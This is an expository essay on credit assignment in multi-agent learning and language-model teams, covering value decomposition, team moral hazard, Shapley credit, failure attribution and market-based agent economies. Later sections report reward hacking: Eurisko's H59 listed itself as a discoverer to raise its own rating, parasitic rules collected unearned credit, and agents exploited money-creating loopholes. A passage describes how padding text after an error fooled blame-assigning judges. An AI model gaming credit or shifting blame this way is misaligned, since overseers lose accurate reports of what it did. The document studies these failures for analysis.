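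QMIX's flexibility helped in a small test with two agents. Agent 1 first chose between two games. One always gave the team a reward of 7. The other gave 8 if both agents chose action B, 1 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. An additive fit to the second game estimates its best outcome at 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5, so agents trained with VDN chose the first game and got 7. Agents trained with QMIX learned the correct value and got 8. In StarCraft II battles, QMIX clearly beat VDN on maps with several types of unit, but the two did about equally well on one map with eight identical units.

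### A game that defeats the sum

Monotonicity rules out tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, used a simple example. Two agents each choose X, Y or Z, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: X | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: Y | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: Z | −12 | 0 | 0 |

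Both should choose X. But if the agents explore uniformly, X earns agent 1 an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while Y and Z each earn −4. The best additive fit adds the row and column averages and subtracts the overall average of −4.44. When both agents choose X, this gives −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, the lowest value of the nine outcomes. Both agents therefore avoid X and the team earns 0. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on the game, it assigned −5.42 to both agents choosing X, again the lowest of the nine.

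The failure depends on how the agents explore. X is the better choice for an agent whose partner chooses it more than 37.5 percent of the time, but a partner exploring uniformly chooses it only 33.3 percent of the time. If both agents had leaned slightly toward X at the start, they could have reached the reward of 8.

QMIX also failed here. In the same experiments, it estimated the value of every outcome involving X as about −8, the average of those five payoffs, and the value of the rest as about 0.

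Son and colleagues solved the game by dropping the requirement that the individual values sum to the joint value everywhere. Their method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted estimate of the joint value alongside the individual values. In the simplest case, the individual values must sum to the joint value at the best joint action, and to at least the joint value elsewhere. The agents' values for X were 3.84 and 4.16, which sum to 8. If agent 1 chose X and agent 2 chose Y, the sum was about 6.1, far above the true −12, but both agents still chose X because 8 was the highest sum. In a harder test, four predators lost points whenever one caught prey alone. With heavier penalties, predators trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, while those trained with one of the two versions of QTRAN still learned to hunt together.

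In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) kept the monotonic mix but changed how much each error counts in training. Their method gives more weight to joint actions whose value the mix underestimates, and they proved that some such weighting always ranks the best joint action first. This method too needs a separate, unrestricted estimate of the joint value.

Their account of why plain QMIX fails on this game is not quite right, though. They measure a fit by its squared error over all nine outcomes, and they say the best monotonic fit gives −12 to every outcome involving X and 0 to the rest. That fit has an error of 400, and the fit with −8 in place of −12 has an error of 320. But a monotonic function that gives 8 to the best outcome and −6 to the other eight has an error of only 288. So in Son and colleagues' experiment, training settled on a worse fit than QMIX could in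 principle have reached. The general limitation is still real, because if the four 0s in the table were 1s, even the best monotonic fit would fail to give the best outcome the highest value.

VDN and QMIX are now mostly of historical interest and serve as standard baselines. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), QTRAN can outperform them in some settings, but newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

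### Holmstrom's theorem

The agents in these experiments don't mind working. People who share a payment usually bear the cost of their own effort, and then the requirement that the shares add up causes a problem that no clever formula can remove. The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the standard proof. It rests on these premises:

1. Two or more members choose their efforts separately, and each bears the cost of its own.
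2. Effort is hidden, so payments can depend only on the joint output.
3. The shares add up to exactly the output, whatever the output turns out to be.
4. Each member maximizes its expected share minus its cost.
5. Output and costs change smoothly with effort, and the efficient effort of every member is above zero.

Efficient effort is the effort that maximizes output minus everyone's costs. Under these premises, no sharing rule makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium, so at least one member can always gain by choosing a different level of effort.

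In a simple example, two members produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e costs the member e²/2. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs e, so the efficient effort is 1 each. Output is then 2, the costs total 1, and the surplus is 1. With equal shares, each member maximizes (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e²/2 and stops at an effort of 1/2, because it receives only half of what it adds. Output falls to 1, the costs total 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75.

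Larger teams lose more surplus. With equal shares, each member of a team of ten chooses an effort of 1/10, and the team produces a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

No rule in which shares change smoothly with output can restore the full surplus. To make the efficient effort worthwhile, a member's share must rise by 1 for every extra 1 of output. This must hold for both members at once, but their shares together can rise by only 1. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" that no rule can work, because it covers only smooth rules. A rule could also contain a sudden drop, such as a penalty for missing a target.

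A better argument covers every rule. Suppose both members plan an effort of 1, and one considers cutting back to 0.5. That member would save 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 in costs. To deter this, the rule must reduce that member's share by at least 0.375 when output falls from 2 to 1.5. Since effort is hidden, the rule can't depend on who cut back, so it must take at least 0.375 from each member, or 0.75 in total. But the shares must add up to output, which has fallen by only 0.5, so at least one member gains by cutting back.

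Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that no rule whose shares always add up to the total can achieve a higher joint profit than fixed percentages. In the two-person case, equal percentages are best, so the highest joint profit any such rule can achieve is 0.75.

### Ways around the theorem

Each remedy gives up one of the premises. Holmstrom's remedy was to bring in an outsider, such as an owner, who covers any shortfall between the output and the payments and keeps any surplus. Suppose the outsider pays each member the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each member then gains 1 for every unit of output it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1. At an output of 2, the payments total 2, but if output falls to 1.5, they total 1 and the outsider keeps 0.5. These payments have the same form as a difference reward, because each member receives the full result minus an amount it can't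 influence.

A penalty can also work, with the outsider paying each member 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Both members working is then an equilibrium, but so is neither working, since reaching 2 alone would cost a member 2 and earn only 1. The penalty also gives the outsider a reason to sabotage the team. If output is 1.9, the outsider keeps all of it, and could afford to pay one member more than 1 for slacking. Without an outsider, the members would have to destroy the 1.9 themselves to enforce the penalty, and they would gain by sharing it instead.

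In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found a penalty under which the shares still add up to the output. In this "massacre" contract, after a bad result, one member chosen at random receives the entire output and the others receive nothing. The penalty works only on members who dislike risk. If members care only about their average reward, the theorem applies, because their expected shares still add up to the output.

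Working together repeatedly can also help, as *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes. Suppose the two members split the output equally every month and agree that if either slacks, both will permanently return to an effort of 1/2. Keeping the agreement earns each of them 0.5 a month. A member who slacks earns 0.625 once and 0.375 from then on, gaining 0.125 now but losing 0.125 in every later month. The agreement holds if each member values next month's earnings at least half as much as this month's.

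The remaining option is better information. If efforts were visible, the Shapley value would solve the two-person case by paying each member its own e. Even partial information can be enough. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that shares out the whole output and still produces efficient effort, if payments can depend on a ranking of the members' efforts.

### When the theorem binds software

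The theorem doesn't apply to most teams of learning programs. The designer can copy a training reward as many times as needed, which in effect makes them an outsider with unlimited funds. The programs also usually lose nothing by working harder, and logs record everything they did, although it may not be possible to tell from a log whether a program reasoned carefully.

The premises can hold again when the shares are real resources. If several companies supply agents for a job and split the customer's fee based only on the final result, each company pays for its own computing and has a reason to use less of it. The same could happen inside one system if agents draw processing time from a fixed pool that depends only on their joint success.

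### Shapley credit in language-model teams

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method from the ride-hailing company Didi and several universities. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out using web search and other tools. All of them are the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

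- whether the team's final answer was correct, which is the same for everyone (weight 0.9);
- the agent's own marginal credit (weight 0.9);
- whether its tool calls were valid (weight 0.1).

SHARP's name refers to Shapley, but its marginal credit is a difference reward. A worker's marginal credit is the team's score minus the score with that worker's contribution masked. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Unlike the Shapley value, SHARP doesn't average over coalitions, and its credits need not add up to the team's score. If two workers find the same fact, both would tend to get 0, like the two surveyors, whereas the Shapley value would give both some credit.

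On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, SHARP scored 50.76, compared with 47.00 for MATPO, a similar planner-worker method in which all agents share one reward. SHARP scored 47.60 when only the planner received marginal credit and 48.00 when only the workers did, so most of the gain came from giving it to both. The test had only 200 questions, and the gain is about one standard error for a single score. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP beat MATPO by 1.75 points, or about 6 percent. The paper's headline gain of 14 percent is over the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained.

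Computing credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. By SHARP's own measure, after training, 13 percent of worker calls helped, 4 percent did harm, and the other 83 percent did not change whether the answer was correct.

In one of two published transcripts, a worker found that Ashkenazi Jews made up 92 percent of the world's Jews in 1931. When the worker's reply was masked, the planner guessed 85 percent, so the worker earned full credit. But the planner had noticed the masking and fallen back on memory. A masked reply is the kind of abnormal input that Chen and colleagues warned about.

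The other question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet. When that reply was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which evidently matched the answer key. The paper therefore presents this as an example of a harmful worker.

### Credit without reruns

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) assigns credit without masking. A language model reads the transcript of a single run and traces each scored part of the final answer back to the statements it relied on. This identifies the smallest sets of agents whose work was sufficient for that part. The method then uses the Shapley formula to divide the score among the agents.

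The surveying team's shares depend on what the transcript shows. If C's report relied only on A's survey, A and C get 6 each and B gets nothing. If either survey would have supported the report, the sufficient sets are A with C and B with C, and the shares are again 2 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C.

In a team of three answering medical questions, this took 85.7 percent fewer model calls than computing the Shapley value by rerunning every coalition. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.81. The saving should be greater in larger teams. So far, though, the close agreement comes from a case chosen to satisfy the theory's assumptions. In more complicated teams, Jiang and colleagues found agents that received little credit but did a lot of damage when they failed, so it is risky to stop checking an agent's work because its score is low.

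### Down to single messages

An agent's share of the reward still doesn't show which of its messages were useful, so Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, proposed dividing the share among the messages. After a successful run, they compute each agent's Shapley value φ by rerunning the task with a fixed baseline in place of some agents. A judge, such as another language model, then labels each message +1 if it advanced the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it worked against it, and 0 if it did neither. Each message receives its label times φ, divided by the number of nonzero labels. They treat failed runs separately, because marking everything after the first error as bad would also punish agents that tried to repair it.

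Yang and colleagues state that an agent's message rewards always add up to φ, but this is true only if no message gets a −1 and at least one gets a +1. Suppose C has a share of 8 and sends four messages labeled +1, +1, −1 and 0. They receive 2.67, 2.67, −2.67 and 0, which total 2.67. Dividing by the sum of the labels would restore the total of 8, but the messages would then get 8, 8, −8 and 0, and the rule could not be applied whenever the labels summed to zero. The wrong total may not matter for training, since the rewards mainly need to indicate which messages to make more likely. Yang and colleagues left testing the proposal to future work.

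## How credit goes wrong when nobody cheats

Credit can go to the wrong actions even if every member of a team is honest. Sometimes the cause is the size of the team or the order in which its members learn. In other cases, members can't see who helped them, or they leave before the result comes in.

### Losing the signal in a large team

Learning can get easier with a few teammates but gets harder with many. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies both effects in agents that learn separately but each receive the average of the team's rewards.

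The simplest example has two locations. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward r available at the second. An agent working alone therefore struggles to learn that visits to the first location are useful. In a team of n, an agent visiting the first location gets at least r/n whenever a teammate is collecting a reward at the same time, so it learns to keep visiting.

Radke and colleagues proved two theorems about such teams, on these assumptions:

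1. All agents have the same reward function before sharing, and they don't communicate.
2. They start with random policies and eventually explore the whole environment.
3. Rewards arrive during the episode, and any agent can collect them.
4. An action that only makes a later reward possible earns a lone agent the minimum reward.

The first theorem states that in some environments, a larger team makes an agent more likely to be rewarded for such an enabling action. The second states that the shared reward's information about the team's behavior falls to zero as the team grows. The reasoning is that an average over many agents stays close to its mean whatever the agents do.

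The second theorem doesn't hold as stated. The average of a hundred coin flips varies less than a single flip, but it has more possible values, so it carries more information about the flips as a group. The information about any one agent's action does shrink. If every agent picks 0 or 1 at random, the average carries 1 bit of information about an agent's action when that agent is alone, 0.5 bits in a team of two, about 0.08 in a team of ten, and about 0.007 in a team of a hundred. This is the same decline as in learnability, and is enough to support the paper's practical conclusion.

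In a simulated version with four locations, a lone agent earned 25.2 percent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5 percent. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns. In a game called Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them covered the same stretch of river.

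Rewards in Cleanup are averaged per agent, so a larger team would earn less from the same orchard even if it coordinated perfectly. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence of a credit problem, as is the finding that agents in larger teams tended to keep acting more randomly after the same amount of training.

### The lazy agent

A lazy agent stops exploring because a teammate already succeeds. Sunehag and colleagues found this when they trained a single central learner to control two agents. Once one agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the joint reward, so training discouraged the second agent from doing anything.

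In the Fetch task, two agents carry items along a corridor, and the team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. Suppose agent 1 can make ten trips alone, for 80 points. If agent 2 wanders around the corridor while learning, agent 1 makes only six trips and agent 2 makes one, for a total of 56. Training therefore favors keeping agent 2 still, even if two skilled agents could make eighteen trips and earn 144.

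Better credit wouldn't solve this. Agent 2's difference reward for wandering is 56 − 80 = −24, which accurately measures its effect. The team is stuck because it has to do worse before it can do better. Unlike the members in Holmstrom's theorem, agent 2 saves no effort by staying idle.

Value decomposition didn't fully solve the problem either, as Sunehag and colleagues still found lazy agents in the one-corridor version of Fetch when each agent had its own network. The laziness disappeared when both agents used the same network, because anything one learned was then available to the other. When they also told each agent which of the two it was, so that the agents could take different roles, the agents learned the task perfectly. Sharing a network can cause trouble when agents' rewards differ greatly, as it did in a task where an apple was worth 10 points if one agent ate it and 1 if the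 other did.

### Help that nobody sees

A neighbor who leaves a parking spot free helps you even if you never find out. Malenfant and Richards call such acts hidden gifts in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and study them with a small task. Two agents move around a grid, each seeing only the nine squares around its position. Each has its own locked door, but they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and if both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent earns another 1. To earn this shared reward, the agent that finds the key first must use it and then drop it for the other. An agent that comes across the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it.

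Malenfant and Richards tested nine methods:

- COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAPPO, which all use joint information during training;
- IPPO, a version of MAPPO in which each agent learns independently;
- MAVEN, which is designed to explore more widely;
- SAF, which lets agents communicate through a learned channel;
- a plain policy gradient method, with a separate learner for each agent.

Each of the ten simulations ran 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the grid, and every agent had a network with memory. Agents trained with any of the nine methods opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Those trained with COMA, VDN, QMIX or QTRAN also dropped the key less often than random agents and did badly at opening single doors.

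Giving agents more information helped only the policy gradient method. When the researchers told agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key, policy gradient, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX agents all still did worse than random. When the researchers also showed each agent its own last action, the policy gradient agents did much better than random, but the other three methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards don't know why, though they suspect that MAPPO's limit on each policy update is part of its problem.

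Dropping the key brings no immediate reward, and it brings a later one only if the partner has learned to use the key. An agent with no record of the drop can't easily connect it to the later reward, so showing the agent its own drop helped. None of these versions showed the drop to the partner, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the difficulty comes from the partner not knowing about it.

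The successful agents were still unreliable. For each agent, the value of dropping the key keeps changing as its partner learns. Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction to each agent's policy update, based on how the expected collective reward changes with the policy. In the version they call self correction, an agent needs only its own policy to compute the correction. Over 26,000 episodes, the policy gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction, but the rates varied least with self correction. LOLA, an older method in which an agent takes its partner's learning into account, had a similar median success rate but was less stable and needs access to the partner's policy.

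Self correction requires the designer to be able to separate individual rewards from the collective one. Its derivation also moves a gradient from the policy to the reward, a step that isn't valid in general, so the case for it rests on experiments with two agents and one small task.

### When members, tasks or abilities change

Suppose a firefighting robot weakens a fire and leaves to recharge, and then a teammate puts it out. The reward arrives while the first robot is away, so its learning algorithm may never connect the reward to the robot's earlier work. Saleh Abadi and Soh call a system open if its members, tasks or abilities can change in this way while it runs.

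They tested the effect on a 3×3 grid with three agents and two fires. The agents didn't move, and at each step they chose only whether to fight a fire or do nothing. The researchers trained two methods, MAPPO and a standard single-agent method called DQN, for 160,000 episodes in each of five conditions:

- *No changes:* both methods earned their highest rewards, and their training errors fell smoothly.
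- *Changing members:* agents dropped out to refill their tanks or repair equipment. Rewards fell significantly, and training became erratic.
- *Changing tasks:* fires grew or shrank, and new ones started. Rewards fell further, although MAPPO's training was slightly steadier than with changing members.
- *Changing abilities:* wear and repairs altered each agent's range, capacity and firefighting power. Rewards fell less than in the previous two conditions.
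- *All three changes:* rewards were lowest, and DQN's training errors kept fluctuating throughout.

Training also took about 20% longer with changes than without. Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that openness causes misplaced credit, but they measured rewards and training errors, not credit itself. A team with absent members and extra fires would earn less reward even if credit were assigned perfectly. To separate the two effects, they would have to compare each team with the best possible team under the same conditions.

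The test was also easier than a fully open system would be. Both methods need fixed-size inputs, so the researchers filled the places of missing agents and fires with blanks. They expect worse results when there is no limit on how many agents or tasks can appear.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a language-model team fails, its designer may have another language model read the transcript and identify the agent and step responsible. This avoids replaying the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming that the team also acts correctly afterwards. Taken literally, this definition could blame a harmless early slip, because it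 assumes that all the later mistakes are fixed too.

Three experts read the transcripts and chose the most serious mistake in each. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. GPT-4o identified the right agent most often, 53.5 percent of the time, when it read the whole transcript at once. It identified the right step most often, 14.2 percent of the time, when it read one step at a time. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never identified the right step. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures, since all of them identified the agent that caused the most failures in one well-developed system.

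The exact step where a run goes wrong is still hard to find. On the same benchmark, *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step reading with one newer setup found the exact step in 27.2 percent of failures and came within three steps in 60.9 percent. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Who&When is also small, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the benchmark's decisive errors tend to come early.

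A much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the cause is known. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple program on the words and letter sequences in each step, and it found the exact step in 90.9 percent of the text-based failures. Its results were much lower on failures that occurred naturally:

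| Failures | Number | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 6,257 | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| AFTraj, natural failures only | 55 | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
| CatchBench, natural failures from Who&When | 126 | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 218 | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

On TraceElephant, RecordRoute found 59 of the 218 errors, and a small open language model with no special training found 52. RecordRoute is more useful for narrowing the search. Its top three choices included the faulty step in 77.8 percent of the CatchBench failures.

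RecordRoute probably scores high on inserted errors because it picks up traces of the insertion. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, it still found 86.8 percent of the errors, even though the masking should have removed most of the evidence of an actual mistake. On agent systems that were not in its training data, it found 49.0 percent, slightly fewer than always picking the last step would have found.

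Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces directly. In one system from Who&When Pro, a word-based program that looked at each step separately identified all 311 inserted errors. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs. In their AFTraj result, shown in the table, a word-based program matched GPT-4.1 overall but found only 20 percent of the natural errors.

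Identifying every faulty agent is also hard. On Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7 percent of 600 conversations. For natural failures, an automatic verdict is a reasonable place to start looking, but a verdict from a single run is too unreliable a basis for choosing which agent to replace.

### Which failures help a manipulator

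Signal loss makes a manipulator harder to detect. In the earlier example of 100 agents that each add +1 or −1 to a total, the other agents' random choices would mostly hide one saboteur's effect, so training would do little to weaken or strengthen the saboteur.

Lazy agents make a team somewhat easier to hijack because the team depends on its one active member. An outsider who takes over that member controls the result, and the idle teammate lacks the skill to replace it. When gifts are hidden, a dishonest member could falsely claim to have left the key. When membership changes, a member can do damage and leave before the bad result arrives.

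Blame based on transcripts is probably the most vulnerable, because the agents under suspicion wrote much of the evidence. Xu and Gao left each inserted error unchanged but filled in the reasoning missing after it with ordinary text about the task. Judges they had trained on the benchmark's labels then lost 31 to 99 percentage points, from scores of at least 99.7 percent. Every answer that became wrong blamed a later step. The two untrained judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, lost 4 and 9 points.

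These runs came from a single agent, and the researchers added the text themselves, so they did not test whether an agent would add such text to escape blame. But an agent that keeps writing after its own mistake could produce similar text, which might shift the blame to whoever acted later.

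## Parts that collect credit they did not earn

In Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, the parts could edit the record that gave them credit. Douglas Lenat of Stanford built it to discover new concepts in areas such as naval fleet and chip design. It also looked for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search.

Eurisko stored every concept and heuristic as a unit with named properties, including a numerical Worth. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that one of the first heuristics the program made, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth of 999. The researchers could not see what was good about it. They monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

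H59 could do this because Eurisko's rules could edit the record that credited them. It needed no plan or intention, because Eurisko made new heuristics by altering old ones, and an alteration that happened to raise a rule's own rating looked just like a successful one. H59 also didn't have to remove the real discoverer's name, so the record still looked plausible.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have rewritten any safeguard. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not change.

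In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) list "self-rewarding" as the typical stable strategy in Eurisko, one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. They preferred a market of programs with encapsulation, which prevents any program from changing another's data or taking its money directly. Encapsulation would have stopped H59, but it does not stop a part from using the system's normal rules to collect payments for work it did not do.

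### The bucket brigade and its parasites

John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, had this second problem. A classifier system contains many simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The rules post messages on a shared board, and one rule's message can satisfy another rule's condition. Reward usually arrives only at the end of a long chain of rules, so Holland needed a way to pass credit back to the beginning. His method, the bucket brigade, works like this:

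1. Rules whose conditions hold bid for the right to act.
2. A rule that wins pays its bid to whichever rules activated it.
3. It acts, and any rule that it activates pays it in turn.
4. The rules that are active when the reward arrives collect the reward.

Suppose the surveyor A and the writer C are rules in such a system. Each starts with a wealth of 10 and always bids a tenth of its wealth. On the first job, A pays 1 to the system for the right to act. C pays 1 to A for the survey, writes the report and collects the reward of 12. A still has 10, and C now has 21. On the second job, A pays 1 again and receives 2.1 from C, so A ends with 11.1. Over many jobs, both bids approach 12, and A's wealth comes to reflect a reward that A never receives directly. Each rule needs information only about its neighbors in the chain.

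Now add a rule P that posts a copy of A's message whenever A posts it. P does no surveying, but it helps activate C, so A and P split C's payment of 12. Each ends up with a wealth of 60, whereas A alone would have had 120. Demski notes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that such parasites were hard to stop, since deciding whom to pay is a complex task and each rule is only a tiny fragment of a thought process. Some researchers gave up on crediting single rules and selected whole rule sets instead.

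A parasite can also do harm at the end of the chain. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that many of Holland's rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment. If P interferes with C's report and reduces the reward from 12 to 10, an equal split gives P a reward of 5. P's reward rises while the global objective falls, so the credit rule is not factored.

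### Conserving money

The first repair was to conserve credit by requiring that the amount one rule gives up equal the total that other rules receive. Jürgen Schmidhuber added this requirement to the bucket brigade in 1987, according to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020).

Without conservation, the system might credit both A and P with the full 12 that C paid. A would then lose nothing to P, and the system could fill up with copies of P. Two rules that activated each other could even gain wealth by trading back and forth without ever earning a reward. Conservation prevents this because the pair's total wealth can rise only if money comes in from outside. It does not remove P, but it ensures that P's income comes out of another rule's.

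Baum and Durdanovic tested systems that broke this rule. In every version that let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit the loophole instead of solving the hard problems. And if a tax on computation removed money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added property rights. Everything in the system has an owner, and no agent has to sell. The machine does this by auctioning the entire world to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act on the world, collect a reward from it or sell it.

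Suppose A has finished the survey and owns the world. C bids 11, pays A, writes the report and collects 12. To get a share, P must buy the world by outbidding C, say at 11.5. But P adds nothing, so C still offers only 11, and P loses 0.5. P can't share the final reward either, because it all goes to the owner. An agent that damages the world while owning it lowers its own selling price.

The owner's right to refuse a sale matters too. The owner can keep the world by making the highest bid, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Baum and Durdanovic removed this protection by choosing the winner at random, with probability proportional to bid, as some classifier systems did. An owner that valued the world at 11 could then lose it to an agent that bid 1. In these runs, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks.

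If agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer under these rules can earn money only by increasing what the system earns from the world. Agents do make bad trades in practice, but those that keep doing so lose their money to others. In Hayek, an agent with enough wealth creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and typically takes a tenth of the copy's profits. An agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital is removed.

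### What Hayek learned to solve

The main test was Blocks World. Each problem has four stacks of colored blocks, and the first stack is a template. The system must move blocks one at a time among the other three stacks until the second stack matches the template. It receives a reward only if it declares that it is done when the two stacks match. A 200-block template can require a very long sequence of moves, so credit must be assigned to actions taken long before the reward.

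Starting from random programs and small problems, Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with templates 200 blocks high. The competing learning methods solved problems with at most eight blocks. A neural network solved four-block problems from the raw description, but needed a hand-coded count of correctly placed blocks to reach eight. Some Hayek runs also used this count.

The gap is partly due to the choice of competitors. A planning program from 1998 solved a related 100-block problem in 11 minutes, although its blocks all started on the table and it was told the goal, which Hayek had to discover from rewards. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 commercial sliding-block puzzles, while genetic programming, a method that evolves whole programs, made no progress on either.

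The first version of Hayek, which Baum (1996) described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, solved large Blocks World problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress. Property rights remove some of the ways agents can make money without helping, but the agents must still be able to find a useful program.

### Paying the second-highest price

Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that earlier bidding schemes made the whole system behave optimally. One difficulty is that a bidder that pays its full bid has a reason to bid less than the world is worth to it. They therefore used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder then can't reduce the price it pays for winning by bidding less, and it may lose the auction if it tries.

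In a chain, charging the winner the second-highest bid can create money. If the bids are 12 and 9, the winner pays 9, but the basic formula used by Chang and colleagues credits the previous owner with 12. They solved this by giving every agent a clone with the same valuation, so that the two highest bids are both 12 and the payment matches the credit. They proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the total reward that the best continuation would bring after its action. If all agents do this, the auction picks the best action at each step.

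The proof doesn't show that learning agents will always reach this equilibrium. Each agent's valuation also depends on what later agents will bid, so an agent can overpay if it expects the next one to overpay.

### An economy of language-model agents

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) argued that such markets were worth revisiting now that language models could serve as the traders. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market in *Economy of Minds*. All their agents use the same language model with fixed weights. Each agent consists of a prompt specifying when it should wake up, a prompt specifying what it should do, a bid and a bank balance.

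At each step, the agents that have woken up bid in an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first. The last agent to act receives the reward for the final result. Between tasks, agents pay rent, and those that run out of money leave the population. Another prompt-writing step creates variations of the richest agents and tries to correct the failures of bankrupt ones.

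The first time a new agent is eligible to bid, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, and its bid never changes afterwards. This guarantees the agent one trial. If the agent isn't worth its bid, it loses money. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland had done, but fixed bids worked best. They connect this with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

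The tests of the system covered five kinds of task. Most agents could do only part of a task, for instance because they had one tool or could write only a short answer.

| Task | Economy of Minds, average | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
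| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average, self-improving agents |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

The paper's headline result for MATH, an improvement from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, comes from the best run. The average run did worse than a single unrestricted agent. The financial and scientific tests had only 20 problems each, so the average gain in financial research was one and a half questions. The data-transfer result is more convincing, since the economy needed 30 rounds and the coding agent used 300.

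The auction may not be the main reason for the gains. In financial research, removing it lowered the average from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, or by about one question. The average fell to 26.0 percent when Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with corrected ones, and to 33.5 percent when they stopped copying successful agents. Selection mattered more than the auction in this test, although the agents' earnings still helped decide which ones survived.

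The agents did develop a sensible division of labor. In the scientific research task, an early success took ten steps, with a verifier repeatedly checking an executor's work. After the executor's prompt had gained its own checks, a later success took three steps and used no verifier. But some of the organization in that task came from the designers, who stopped one role from acting twice in a row and restricted who could give the final answer.

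### Could anyone cheat this economy?

Qi and colleagues report no exploits in their experiments. They tested one threat by adding a generalist agent, with access to every financial research tool, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while some specialists grew to five to eight agents each. This is evidence against a monopoly by a generalist, but the test did not include an agent that cheats.

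They also proved that a "malicious" agent, meaning one that always bids more than it can expect to earn, eventually goes bankrupt. The proof doesn't cover an agent that does harm at a profit. It also assumes that the payoffs have a stable distribution, which may not be true while the agents making the payments keep changing.

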